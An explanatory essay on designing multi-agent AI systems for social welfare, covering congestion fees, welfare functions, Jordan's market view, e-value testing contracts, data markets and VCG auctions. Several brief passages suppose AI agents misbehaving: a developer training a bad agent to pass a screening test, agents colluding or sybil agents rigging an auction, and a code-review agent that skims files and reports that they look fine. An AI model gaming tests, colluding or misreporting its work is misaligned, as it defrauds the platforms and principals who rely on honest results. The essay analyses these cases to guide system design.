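# Designing multi-agent AI systems for social welfare

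## What it means to design a system of AI agents for social welfare

In a multi-agent AI system, several AI agents act at the same time and affect one another's results. An agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal, such as buying computing time or negotiating a price, usually on behalf of a person or an organisation. Designing such a system for social welfare means choosing its rules, its payments, its participants and the information they get so that everyone the system affects, taken together, ends up as well off as possible. Most of the tools come from game theory and welfare economics, which are decades older than AI agents. The need is newer because agents now work for many different users on the same infrastructure, where one agent's choice changes what is left for the rest.

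Designing a system of AI agents for social welfare is different from improving each agent. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two ways an AI system can be aligned with human goals. A system has "direct alignment" if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on other people, and "social alignment" if it pursues society's goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. The model works as intended, but political polarisation rises sharply, and the developer carries on.

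### Ten agents and a shared tool

Suppose ten agents each act for a different person or organisation, called the agent's stakeholder. Each agent has one job to finish and can use either of two tools. The private tool takes 11 minutes, whatever the other agents do. The shared tool takes one minute per user, so a job takes one minute if only one agent uses it and ten minutes if all ten do. Each agent aims only to finish its own job as soon as possible.

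Using the shared tool takes 10 minutes even if all nine others use it, and less if fewer do, so it is always faster than the 11-minute option. All ten therefore choose the shared tool and spend 100 minutes in total. This is an equilibrium, a state in which no party gains by changing only its own behaviour, and it is the only one in this example.

It is also wasteful. If k agents use the shared tool, the total time is

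T(k) = k² + 11 × (10 − k)

which comes to 100 at k = 10 but only 80 at k = 5 (25 + 55) and again 80 at k = 6 (36 + 44). No other number of users does better. The group loses 20 minutes because of an externality, a cost or benefit that one party's action puts on others and that it does not itself bear. The tenth agent to join the shared tool saves one minute for its own stakeholder and adds a minute to each of nine other jobs. At the best outcome the remaining users still slow each other down, though. As Korinek and Balwit point out, the aim is to weigh externalities properly, and that seldom means cutting them to zero.

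The puzzle is a small variant of a two-road problem that the economist Arthur Pigou published in 1920. The standard measure for such problems is the price of anarchy, the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Here it is 100/80, or 1.25. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) describes this measure as the cost of a lack of coordination, rather than of information or computing power. *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) proves that when delay grows linearly with use, the worst-case ratio is 4/3 for a very large number of tiny users and 5/2 for a finite number of separate players, which more closely resembles a handful of agents.

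### A better model in every seat

Replacing each of the ten agents with one that reasons better leaves the total at 100 minutes, because the new agents also work out that 10 is less than 11, only faster and more reliably. If two of the old agents used to choose the private tool by mistake, leaving eight on the shared one, the upgrade does harm by raising the total from 86 minutes to 100.

In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, though all could be better off if all cooperated. Some experiments with language models find this pattern. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) put models into public goods games, in which each player can pay into a common pot that benefits everyone or keep its money and still benefit from what others pay in. It reports that traditional models cooperated about as well as humans do, while models built to reason at length often kept their money. The finding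 does not hold everywhere. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents tend to cooperate if they get the chance in a network resource game and in a Cournot game (a market in which the players' combined output sets the price), though the result depends on the prompt and the model. When sellers in a Cournot market cooperate, buyers pay more, so whether this cooperation is good depends on whose welfare is counted.

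*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven very small language models competed repeatedly for a resource that only some of them could use at once. When there was room for fewer than about half, populations of diverse models that also learned from reward overloaded the resource more often than the simplest population did. When there was more room, they overloaded it less often. But the simplest population was a formula in which each member tried for access with a probability equal to capacity divided by population, so it had roughly the right answer built in. This makes it an odd stand-in for less intelligent agents. The result is better read as a warning that learning can synchronise agents than as a law about intelligence.

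The best evidence on current models shows a different failure, in which groups of agents leave usable capacity idle. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each agent one job and a choice between two simulated servers. In the final round, nine jobs remained. Server A could take six and server B two, so eight jobs could have finished. Every agent saw a record showing that A was working again after a failure. Agents running on four of the five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, sent nearly all the jobs to A, and about six finished. Agents running on the fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, tended to choose B, and an average of 4.88 jobs finished.

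Unlike the ten agents on the shared tool, these agents were not in equilibrium, because each could have done better by switching to B. With eight others at A, an agent choosing A had a 6 in 9 chance of success, while one choosing B was certain to succeed. Ezaki and colleagues had not told the agents how many jobs remained, but when they gave two of the models that number, the crowding persisted. Giving each agent in a group a different random number, with no instruction on what to do with it, raised Sol's completions from 6.00 to 7.25. When all nine agents got the same number, completions fell to 5.12. Across all the groups, the two conditions used exactly the same prompts and differed only in how the prompts were distributed among the agents. Gemini improved in a similar way, while the results for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna hardly changed.

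Some losses come from agents reasoning correctly about their own interest, and others come from identical agents failing to spread out. The price of anarchy captures only losses at an equilibrium, so it would miss those on the two servers. A stronger model might in principle fix the server problem, although two of the models that crowded onto server A were running with medium reasoning effort. A stronger model cannot fix the tool problem as long as each agent serves only its own stakeholder.

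### A fee that changes the outcome

A mechanism is the set of rules that determine who may do what in an interaction, who learns what, who gets what and who pays. Mechanism design means choosing those rules so that self-interested parties bring about a desired outcome. The ten agents need only one rule, that anyone who uses the shared tool pays a fee worth 5.5 minutes.

With five users, each now faces 5 minutes on the shared tool plus the fee of 5.5, for a total of 10.5. This is less than the 11 for the private tool, so they stay. A sixth user would face 11.5 and prefer the private tool. The number of users settles at five and the total time at 80 minutes, without any change to the models. The fee is based on the externality, since a sixth user would add a minute to each of the other five jobs. Any fee between 5 and 6 would keep the number at five.

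What happens to the fees matters just as much. The five users of the shared tool pay a total of 27.5 minutes' worth. If the platform keeps the fees, all ten agents are worse off than before the fee was introduced, because the users now bear 10.5 minutes each and the others 11, instead of 10. If the fee is an artificial delay, which nobody can hand back, the group's total rises to 107.5 minutes. Everyone gains only if the platform returns the fees to the group, 2.75 minutes' worth to each agent, so that the users bear 7.75 and the others 8.25. A payment that changes incentives but only moves value between parties is called a transfer.

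*When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes* (Jalota, Solovey and colleagues, 2021) proves a much more general version for road traffic. When drivers differ in income and value of time, there are tolls and lump-sum refunds that lower the total cost, leave every group of drivers better off and do not increase inequality. The refunds do not depend on the route a driver takes. The proof makes the strong assumptions that the planner knows each group's income, value of time and destination, and that drivers ignore the refund when they pick a route.

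The small example also depends on the assumption about refunds. If an agent takes into account that it gets back a tenth of its own fee, its net fee is 4.95, and a sixth agent then joins because it faces 10.95 instead of 11. The total is still 80, but only because five and six users happen to produce the same total. Splitting each agent's fee among the other nine removes the problem. Other systems may not have such a tie. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) shows that with a finite number of players, charging each one for the extra delay it causes guarantees that some equilibrium is optimal, but the worst equilibrium can be worse than with no charge at all. A designer therefore has to check every state in which the agents might settle.

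### Scoring the outcome for everyone

"As well off as possible, taken together" needs a formula. The usual starting point is utility, a number that says how good an outcome is for one party. A social welfare function then turns everyone's utilities into one score. If u₁ to uₙ are the utilities of n parties, three common choices are:

- the sum, or utilitarian function: W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
- the product, or Nash function, after the mathematician John Nash: W = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ (for utilities above zero)
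- the minimum, or Rawlsian function, after the philosopher John Rawls: W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

The sum of individual welfare doesn't depend on how that welfare is distributed, while the minimum depends only on whoever is worst off. The product is a compromise between the two, since it rises with every gain but drops steeply when anyone's welfare gets close to zero.

Suppose a job takes 12 minutes by hand, and let utility be the minutes saved. With all ten agents on the shared tool, each stakeholder saves 2 minutes, so the sum is 20, the product is 1,024 and the minimum is 2. With the fee and the refund, the sum is 40, the product is about 1.03 million and the minimum is 3.75. All three scores rise, but they would not all rise if five agents were simply ordered onto the slower tool without compensation. The example assumes that a minute is worth the same to every stakeholder, and how to compare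 their minutes is a harder question.

### Model design and system design

The shared tool makes it possible to set the two kinds of design side by side.

| | Model design | System design |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer chooses | Weights, training data, prompts | Rules, payments, information, participants |
| What the designer looks for | An optimum: the best behaviour on a given task | An equilibrium: how the parties will respond to the rules |
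| What the score covers | One agent's success at its tasks | The outcomes of everyone affected |
| Verdict on ten agents sharing one tool | Each agent made its best available choice | The group spent 100 minutes where 80 would do |

The difficult part of designing a system of AI agents is predicting its equilibrium. Someone tuning a model can hold the test fixed and watch the score, but changing a rule also changes what every agent does next. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that formal rules can lead agents to organise collectively in ways nobody intended.

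In *Towards Socially-Beneficial Multi-Agent Systems*, Madmon (2026) says a system should deliver stability, efficiency and fairness, and describes GLEE, a benchmark in which language models bargain, negotiate and persuade. GLEE scores each agent's own performance separately from the efficiency and fairness of the joint outcome. An agent that takes as much as it can from its counterpart can therefore score well on its own performance and badly on the joint outcome.

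Researchers disagree about how far good agents add up to a good system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) claims without qualification that "alignment does not compose", but notes that its supporting studies use different notions of alignment and that none shows the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The theoretical case does not need that evidence. In *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026) assume that agents serve their own objectives perfectly, and let five of them draw on a resource of limited capacity. Once use reaches capacity, each further unit an agent takes brings it a gain of 1 and does 1.6 of damage in total. The agent bears only a fifth of that damage, or 0.32, so every agent takes as much as it can.

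*Position* (2026) agrees that improving the components is not enough, since changing only the order in which agents with fixed roles speak can swing the result. But it lists mechanism design among the remedies that fall short. It seems to use the term more narrowly, to mean mainly better ways of aggregating answers. If a mechanism includes who acts when and who sees what, then the speaking order is part of what the system designer sets.

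Not every system-level proposal aims at social welfare. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes moving alignment from the model to the system through "roles, incentives, observability and accountability". This is system design, but the paper's stated goal is for agents to behave as their human modellers prefer, and a system could meet that goal while still treating bystanders badly.

### One owner or many

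If one company owns all ten agents, it alone bears the loss of the 100 minutes. It can order five agents to use the private tool, or change the agents' goals, without having to persuade anyone. Many practical problems with agent teams are of this kind. Mumcu and Yilmaz mention agents in a shared coding project whose edits collide, and agents that retry failed requests so aggressively that they exhaust the whole team's usage limit. These can be hard engineering problems, but the owner has the authority and the motive to solve them.

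A team of AI agents can work well and satisfy its owner without being good for society. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites an experiment with models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In that experiment, organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethical criteria.

With ten different owners, nobody can give the order, and each stakeholder knows how urgent its own job is while the platform does not. This is an information asymmetry, in which one party knows something relevant that another does not and may have reason to hide it. If the platform reserves the shared tool for urgent jobs, all ten agents will report that their jobs are urgent. The designer needs rules that are incentive compatible, under which each party does best by reporting truthfully or acting as intended. The fee partly achieves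 this, because a stakeholder with time to spare has no reason to pay it. Auctions extend this idea, as do contracts, which tie payments or permissions to observable outcomes such as a finishing time. Somebody has to run all of these mechanisms. A platform that changes the parties' options, payments or information in this way is a mediator, and the owners have to accept it.

### Five views of what to work on

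*Designing Incentives for Networked Multi-agent Systems* (Song, 2026) outlines two ways to reach good collective outcomes. A central designer can set rules, or agents can learn to cooperate by interacting. There are at least five positions in the wider debate, and each implies a different way to treat the ten agents.

One approach would make the whole system a market in which agents buy and sell places on the shared tool. Another would change only the rules, by setting the fee or replacing it with an auction or contract, and leave the agents selfish. Some people would instead influence which agents the owners deploy, arguing that owners choose agents for private advantage, much as the agents choose tools. Others would build prosocial agents, whose own objective gives weight to the welfare of others. An agent that valued everybody's minutes equally would never become the seventh user of the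 shared tool. The remaining view is that only the individual agent is worth designing, because capable agents that are free to make deals could gain the available 20 minutes by agreeing that some of them will pay the others to leave.

Whether they would strike that deal depends partly on how markets of agents perform with and without designed rules, which is an empirical question. The views also differ on whether to count only the ten stakeholders' minutes or also those of people who never sent an agent. Someone also has to set the fee, and it is an open question why an owner would join a platform that charges one when a competing platform does not.

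## The view that AI systems should be designed as markets

In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025), Michael I. Jordan argues that people who build AI systems should think of them as markets rather than artificial minds. Jordan is a statistician and computer scientist at Inria Paris and the University of California, Berkeley. He thinks engineers who pursue the field's usual goal, a machine that matches or beats a human thinker, overlook how much of human intelligence comes from dealing with other people. He also complains that they treat the social consequences of their technology as an afterthought.

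Jordan's argument starts with the language model, whose answers rest on text that a vast number of people wrote, even though a user seems to be talking to a single entity. Where those people agreed, the model can turn their agreement into useful abstractions. Jordan therefore thinks it is as fair to compare a language model to a culture as to a person. Like a culture, a model has contributors, and one can ask what they get out of it.

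Jordan prefers to compare the larger system around the model to a market. Markets coordinate people who each know only a little, spread risk and keep working over long periods. In his sense, they were intelligent before computers existed, and machine learning could make them more so. He wants the goals of the people taking part "to be understood and respected, not designed". The designer works instead on who interacts with whom, who learns what and who pays.

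The abstract of the first version, from July 2025, called for "system-level designs in which social welfare is a first-class citizen". The abstract of the December 2025 revision refers to algorithm design instead. This seems a narrower aim, although most of the revised paper is still about markets and how to improve social welfare through them.

### Mice in a maze

Jordan uses an example from behavioural psychology to show why the group matters. A mouse learns that the left branch of a maze holds twice as much food as the right. If it is alone in the maze, it should always go left, but real mice do so only about two-thirds of the time, which looks like a mistake.

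Choosing at random makes sense when there are many mice. Suppose there are 300 mice, with 200 portions on the left and 100 on the right. If all the mice go left, 100 of them go hungry while the 100 portions on the right go uneaten. If each mouse goes left with a probability of two-thirds, nearly all of them eat, without anyone telling them where to go. This is an equilibrium, because no mouse can expect to do better by changing its habit.

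The same method would have helped in the two-server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues. If each agent had independently picked the larger server with a probability of three-quarters, an average of 7.4 jobs would have finished, compared with about six in most groups.

But the mice are an easy case, because what is best for each of them is also best for the group. The ten agents with a shared tool are a harder case, because a selfish agent needs a price or some other incentive to stay away from it, and randomising doesn't provide one.

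### Three styles of thinking

Jordan asks designers to combine three styles of thinking. Computational thinking means building large systems out of modules and abstractions, as programmers do. Inferential thinking means reasoning from data to the population it came from, while tracking the likely error. Economic thinking means considering what participants want and know, and how they will respond to incentives.

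He illustrates the first two with a medical database. A programmer can protect patients' privacy by adding random noise to every answer the database returns, while trying to keep the noisy answers close to the exact ones. A statistician would want the noisy answers to be close to the truth about the whole population rather than to the exact answers from the database, because the patients in it are only a sample and the doctor wants to know about the next patient. An economist would add that patients weigh their privacy against whatever they get for sharing their data, and that some may not share it at all.

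One of Jordan's examples combines inferential and economic thinking. AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures, can give confidence intervals that are far too narrow for unusual proteins, for which few measurements exist. Jordan and colleagues developed a correction called prediction-powered inference, in which a researcher measures some cases directly and uses the model's errors on those cases to adjust the estimate and its error bars. The method also changes incentives, because a supplier has less reason to slant its predictions if it knows customers will check them against their own measurements.

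Jordan thinks machine learning has neglected information asymmetry in particular. Researchers often treat uncertainty as a shortage of data, and more data does reduce statistical error. In the Thriving on Overload podcast interview *Michael I. Jordan on a collectivist perspective on AI, humble genius* (2025), he gives the example of an employer who has to set a wage without knowing how good the worker is. The worker does know, and she may pretend to be better than she is to get more money, or worse so that she can take it easy. Asking her more questions doesn't solve the problem, because she has a reason to mislead the employer in those answers too.

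Economists deal with private information by offering people a menu of options. An airline does not know which passengers would pay for comfort, so it offers everyone the same list of fares, and passengers reveal their preferences by choosing. Jordan concludes that even a superintelligence could not simply tell everyone the right answer, because it would lack the information people keep private.

This seems slightly too strong. A company with detailed records of somebody's purchases can often guess what they would pay, so more data does reduce some information asymmetries. But once people know that their purchases affect the prices they see, they have a reason to shop differently, which makes the new records less reliable than the old ones.

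### Testing a product that only the seller understands

The most fully developed part of Jordan's programme is a contract for products whose quality only the seller knows. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) explain it in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* with the example of a regulator and a drug company, and Jordan's own paper uses a buyer and a supplier.

They start with an ordinary drug trial that costs $10 million, which 80% of effective drugs pass and 5% of useless ones pass by chance. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless can expect to earn $5 million, less than the trial costs. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company can expect a $40 million profit, so it applies. If companies tested 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be useless. In the terms of mechanism design, *Hypothesis testing with e-values*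 (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) says the usual way of testing is not incentive compatible, because it does nothing to discourage a company that knows it is selling a placebo.

Bates and colleagues solve this by tying the reward to the strength of the evidence. The company chooses a payout rule f from a menu and pays the cost C of a trial. The trial produces evidence Z, and the company receives a licence to earn at most f(Z). To keep out bad products, the average payout for a bad product must not exceed the cost of the trial:

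E[f(Z)] ≤ C, or equivalently E[f(Z)/C] ≤ 1

Statisticians call f(Z)/C an e-value because it is never negative and its mean is at most 1 when the product is bad. Bates and colleagues prove that a contract makes bad products unprofitable if and only if every payout rule on the menu is an e-value multiplied by C.

For instance, a supplier stakes 1 on a test and receives 1.8 if the product passes and 0.2 if it fails. A bad product passes half the time and a good one 90% of the time. Their average payouts are:

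- bad product: 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1
- good product: 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.64

On average, the supplier of a bad product earns nothing and the supplier of a good one gains 0.64. The payouts are based on how likely a good product is to pass or fail compared with a bad one. A good product is 1.8 times as likely to pass (0.9/0.5) and 0.2 times as likely to fail (0.1/0.5).

An honest supplier can build on a gain of 0.64 by continuing to test and staking everything it has won so far. After ten tests, a supplier whose good product passes nine has about 40 times its original stake, while one whose bad product passes five has less than a hundredth of it left. A bad product can still get lucky, but *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) explains that the probability of its e-value reaching 20 or more is at most 1 in 20.

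The regulator does not need to know how much the market is worth. Bates and colleagues show that a company free to choose any such payout rule, and seeking to maximise its expected earnings, will choose one that pays the whole market value R if the evidence clears a certain bar and nothing otherwise. The bar is set so that a bad product would clear it with probability C/R, where C is the cost of the trial. For a $10 million trial, the false-approval rate is 10% if the market is worth $100 million and 1% if it is worth $1 billion.

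They also calculate what a company could expect to gain by submitting a placebo under three simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval rules, assuming the trials cost $50 million.

| Evidence required | Chance a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in both of two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
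| Success in one stricter trial | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

These figures leave out lawsuits, reluctant insurers and damaged reputations, which make bluffing less attractive. Still, based on these figures, a looser standard seems most dangerous for the most profitable drugs. Adopting the full contract would be a bigger step, because it requires someone who can cap profits, and the FDA does not do that.

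The model also assumes that the company knows how good its product is, which Bates and colleagues admit is seldom true. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) extends the idea to companies with different private beliefs about their products. Each company chooses from a menu of contracts with different costs, rewards and standards of evidence, and the regulator can infer the company's beliefs from its choice.

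A marketplace could use the same kind of contract to screen AI agents, with developers staking money on a test. But the guarantee holds only if the developer cannot secretly influence the result, as Bates and colleagues assume. If a developer trained a bad agent on the test until it passed 70% of the time, the payouts of 1.8 and 0.2 would average 1.32, so the developer would profit from cheating.

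### Musicians, listeners and brands

Jordan's main example of a working market is recorded music. Under the usual online model, musicians upload songs, listeners stream them, and the platform makes money from subscriptions or advertising. The platform has little reason to pass much of that money on to the musicians, and Jordan adds that it has a strong incentive to replace them with generative AI.

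His alternative adds brands, which need music for their products and advertising. One recommendation system links musicians and listeners, and others connect the brands. When a brand needs a song, a model finds one that suits its image and audience, and the artist gets paid at that moment. The system then measures how the audience reacts. Other brands can see the result, and those that want to reach the same audience have a reason to approach the artist themselves.

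This is the design behind UnitedMasters, a music company. Jordan discloses that he sits on its board and consulted on the design. He reports that the company has signed more than 1.5 million musicians and that its customers include the NBA, Bose and State Farm, and he describes it as a collectivist AI system that has created jobs. The number of musicians signed is weak evidence of job creation, because it does not show how many of them earn a living this way or whether they make more than they would from streaming. The design also favours musicians whose songs suit advertisements. Still, it gives musicians a source of income that does not depend on charging listeners or on the goodwill of a streaming platform.

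### Users, platforms and data buyers

Jordan's other market has three layers. A platform provides a service, such as access to credit, and learns from its users' data. If its fees do not cover its costs, it also sells data to third parties for uses such as market research. The platform and the buyer gain from the sale, but the user loses privacy and gets no new service in return, so she may leave the platform.

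Jordan suggests that platforms promise to add a specified amount of random noise to the data before selling it. He would let the platforms choose the amount. Users would shop around for privacy, which would push the noise up, while buyers would pay less for noisy data, which would push it down. He writes that finding where the noise level would settle requires modeling the system as a game and finding its equilibria.

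*On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) had already done so for one version of the game. The platforms first decide whether to enter the market and how much noise to add. The user then decides which platforms to join, the platforms set their prices, and the buyer chooses whose data to buy. Jordan is right that platforms add some noise. But if the user cares enough about privacy, they add only enough to get her to join, and she ends up no better off than if she had joined none of them. This is because whenever she stands to gain from joining, a platform can reduce its noise a little and charge the buyer more, and she will still join.

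A numerical case shows who gets what. Let each platform's service be worth 0.5 to the user and 0.5 to the platform, and let it cost the platform 0.6 to provide. Each unit of information that reaches the buyer is worth 1 to the buyer and costs the user 2 in lost privacy. If the platforms' data are equally informative, the model gives these utilities:

| | User | Platforms (total) | Data buyer | Sum |
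|---|---|---|---|---|
| One platform | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Two platforms | 0 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Two platforms, with a minimum noise level that halves what the buyer learns | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Two platforms, with a ban on selling data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a second platform doubles the sum of utilities, but the user gets none of the increase. The buyer benefits because the platforms' data overlap, so neither can charge for more than its own data adds to the other's. Competition is therefore a success by the standard of total utility, but it makes no difference to the worst-off party.

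Banning data sales does not help in this case, because neither platform can cover its costs without them and both close. The minimum noise level keeps both open and gives most of the benefit to the user. Fallah and colleagues prove that a ban is best for the user if every platform can survive without selling data. If some cannot, and buyers value the data highly enough, a suitable minimum noise level is better than a ban. It is better still to ban sales by the platforms that can survive without them and let the others sell only noisy data.

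The model has one representative user and one buyer, so it leaves out cases where one person's data reveals something about another. It still casts some doubt on Jordan's suggestion that the platforms choose the noise level, because in the model the user benefits from a rule rather than from competition between platforms.

### Deciding who should gain

Trading can make the total larger without settling who should gain. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, want designers to decide this explicitly. Their position paper, which first appeared in February 2025, proposes social welfare as a core principle of machine learning, alongside established ones such as generalisation. They define it as an average of weighted utilities:

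welfare = E[w(x) × u(x, y; π)]

Here π is the policy that allocates a limited resource, u is the utility that a person with features x and outcome y gets from it, and w(x) is the weight given to that person. A social planner, such as a government or a platform's management, chooses the weights.

Rosenfeld and Xu's main example is a school that uses a model to decide which students get extra help with a final exam. Suppose there is one place left. With help, Ann has a 90% chance of passing and Ben has a 60% chance, and neither would pass without it. If passing is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Ben, the expected benefit is 0.9 from helping Ann and 1.8 from helping Ben. A model that maximises the number of passes picks Ann, while one that maximises welfare with equal weights picks Ben. But if the school asks the students how much passing matters to them, both have a reason to exaggerate. Some selected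 students may also turn down the offer, leaving places empty.

A designer who follows Rosenfeld and Xu has to work out what is scarce and why people compete for it, what each party knows that the others do not, and how people will respond to the system. The designer also has to state how much each person's benefit counts. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that a designer who trains a model for accuracy alone has already made this choice, because training this way counts a correct prediction as equally valuable for everyone.

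This differs somewhat from Jordan's view. In the Thriving on Overload interview, he explains social welfare through road design, which aims to keep everyone's total travel time low. That total gives every minute the same weight, whoever spends it. Rosenfeld and Xu would have a planner set the weights openly. A market without a planner has weights too, since people with more money to spend have more influence over what it provides.

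Rosenfeld and Xu address the objection that better predictions will eventually solve these problems. They argue that scarcity is inherent in any social system, however good its technology, but allow that events may prove them wrong. They also acknowledge that critics object to welfare economics because it requires a central planner and comparisons of utility between people.

### Paying the contributors

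Jordan calls his examples qualitative, and they are sketches. There are proofs for the testing contract and the data market, but they depend on strong assumptions. He does not compare the music market with streaming. Part of his case rests on the faults of current language models, such as overconfidence, and weakens as the models improve. His argument from information asymmetry would still hold, because even a flawless model would lack the information that the other side had chosen to hide.

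The bigger gap concerns the language model he starts with. The main text of the paper gives no rule for how much each person should get if the model is the work of a vast number of people. This question hardly comes up in the music market, because a brand uses a particular song by a particular artist, whereas an answer from a language model may draw on millions of texts.

One option is to pay each contributor whatever the model would lose without that person's work. The data buyer pays the platforms this way, so it pays less than their data are worth when the data overlap. In the two-platform case without regulation, it pays 0.33 for information worth 0.50. With more overlap, the rule can give absurd results. If 1,000 people have each explained the same fact equally well, the model loses nothing when any one of them drops out, so none of them is paid.

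The Shapley value, a standard formula from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each contributor adds across every order in which they could have joined. Each of the 1,000 would get a thousandth of what the fact is worth. But somebody who posted another 1,000 copies under different names would collect half the total.

Jordan's 2026 talks, as their organisers describe them, restate his general position and do not propose a payment rule. According to the abstract of his January talk at Oxford (OxTalks, 2026), agents may supply data, and be honest, only if it is in their interest. Any payment rule would have to account for this. In May, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026) presented his argument that AI is the wrong way to frame the technology. LSE's *A collectivist, economic perspective on AI* (2026) announces a lecture on 21 October, where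 he will argue for looking at AI as both a single agent and a collective of people, machines and institutions. The economist Maximilian Kasy will respond.

Jordan's paper does not give a rate that a company could use to pay its contributors today. The best defence of this omission is that the field is young. Jordan compares AI with chemical and electrical engineering, which had solid scientific foundations, and admits that AI has no equivalent: "We are winging it." He expects machine-learning markets to create new roles, such as auditors, brokers and insurers. Perhaps people in one of these roles will work out what a contribution is worth.

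## The view that the designer should set the rules: payments, auctions and contracts

The fee on the shared tool led ten selfish agents to the best outcome without changing any of them. Mechanism designers try to do the same in harder cases, starting with the outcome they want and working back to the rules. Jordan's testing contract belongs to the same tradition, but Jordan starts with a market and adds rules where it goes wrong.

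### Working back from the outcome

Suppose a cloud platform has two computing slots to allocate tonight. Agents A, B and C act for three different companies, and each wants one slot. A designer would go through six steps:

1. Name the parties and what each of them knows. Each agent knows what a slot is worth to its company, but the platform does not.
2. Choose the welfare function. Here it is the total value of the jobs that run.
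3. Work out what the platform can observe. It sees the bids and whether a job ran, but it never sees what the job was really worth.
4. Write the rules for who gets a slot and who pays.
5. Check the incentives. The designer looks for an agent that could gain by misreporting, by staying away or by making a deal with another agent.
6. Test the rules with agents that learn, since real agents may miss the equilibrium that the designer calculated or settle in a different one.

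For the fourth step, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, divide the rules into two parts. A decision rule x picks the outcome, and a transfer rule m determines what each party receives or pays. Party i then ends up with

vᵢ = uᵢ(x, θᵢ) + mᵢ

where θᵢ is what only party i knows, such as the value of its job, and mᵢ is negative if it pays. The transfers may not add up to more than zero, so the platform never hands out more money than it collects.

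Economists have usually stopped at the fifth step, with a proof, while most work on AI agents tries to add the sixth. Song considers combining designed rules with learning agents a promising area of research.

### An auction for computing slots

Suppose a platform has two slots to allocate, and a slot is worth $10 to agent A, $7 to B and $4 to C. Giving the slots to A and B creates the most value, $17. If the platform gave them for free to the agents that claimed the highest values, all three would exaggerate. If each winner paid its own bid, A would want to bid just over $4, but it would have to guess C's bid, and a wrong guess could give C a slot that is worth more to A.

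The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which takes its name from the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, removes the need to guess. The platform picks the winners whose bids have the highest total. Each winner then pays the loss that it causes the others:

payment = (best total the others could have had without this agent) − (total the others get with it)

Without A, the other two would get both slots, worth $7 + $4 = $11 to them. With A there, they get $7, so A pays the difference of $4. Without B, the others would get $10 + $4 = $14. With B there, they get $10, so B also pays $4. C pays nothing.

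Under these rules, an agent's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does. B would still pay $4 if it bid $5 instead of $7. If it bid $3, it would lose a slot worth $7 that it could have had for $4. If C bid $8, it would push out B and pay $7 for a slot worth $4 to it. More generally, a winner's gain equals the total value for everyone minus an amount that its bid cannot change, so an agent gains most when it helps the platform find the highest total.

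Like the fee on the shared tool, the payment charges for an externality, but the platform doesn't need to know its size in advance. As with that fee, it matters where the money goes. If the platform shared the $8 equally among all three agents, C could bid $6 instead of $4, which would raise the price for both winners to $6 and increase C's payout.

### When two bidders cheat together

Now suppose A needs both slots for one large job worth $10, and a single slot is worth nothing to it. B and C each want one slot, which is worth $2 to each. If everyone bids truthfully, A wins both slots and pays $4, because that is the total value B and C would have got if A had not bid.

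| Bid by A for the pair | Bid by B | Bid by C | Winners | Payments | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2 | $2 | A | A pays $4 | $10 |
| $10 | $10 | $2 | B and C | B pays $8 | $4 |
| $10 | $10 | $10 | B and C | None | $4 |

B would lose money by exaggerating alone, since it would pay $8 for a slot worth $2. But if B and C both bid $10, neither appears to cause the other bidders any loss. Without B, the best total for the others would still be $10, which is what C claims to get with B there. Both therefore win for free, and welfare falls from $10 to $4.

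This is also an equilibrium. Neither B nor C can do better by changing its bid alone, and A would have to pay $20 to win back slots worth $10. The auction is still incentive compatible in the usual sense, because no agent can gain by lying on its own, but that doesn't rule out two agents gaining by lying together.

B and C may even belong to the same company. A company that would earn a total of $4 from two slots can register two agents under different names and have each bid $10. This should worry anyone running auctions for AI agents, because starting another agent costs almost nothing. A minimum price of $3 per slot would stop this particular pair, but the platform would need a rough idea of what the slots are worth to set that price, and it runs the auction to find that out. Checking who owns each agent seems more promising, although it doesn't help if separate owners collude.

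### Paying for actions that nobody can see

An auction deals with hidden information, which economists call adverse selection when one side can exploit it. Hidden action, or moral hazard, is a separate problem. For example, an agent hired to review code may skim the files and report that they look fine.

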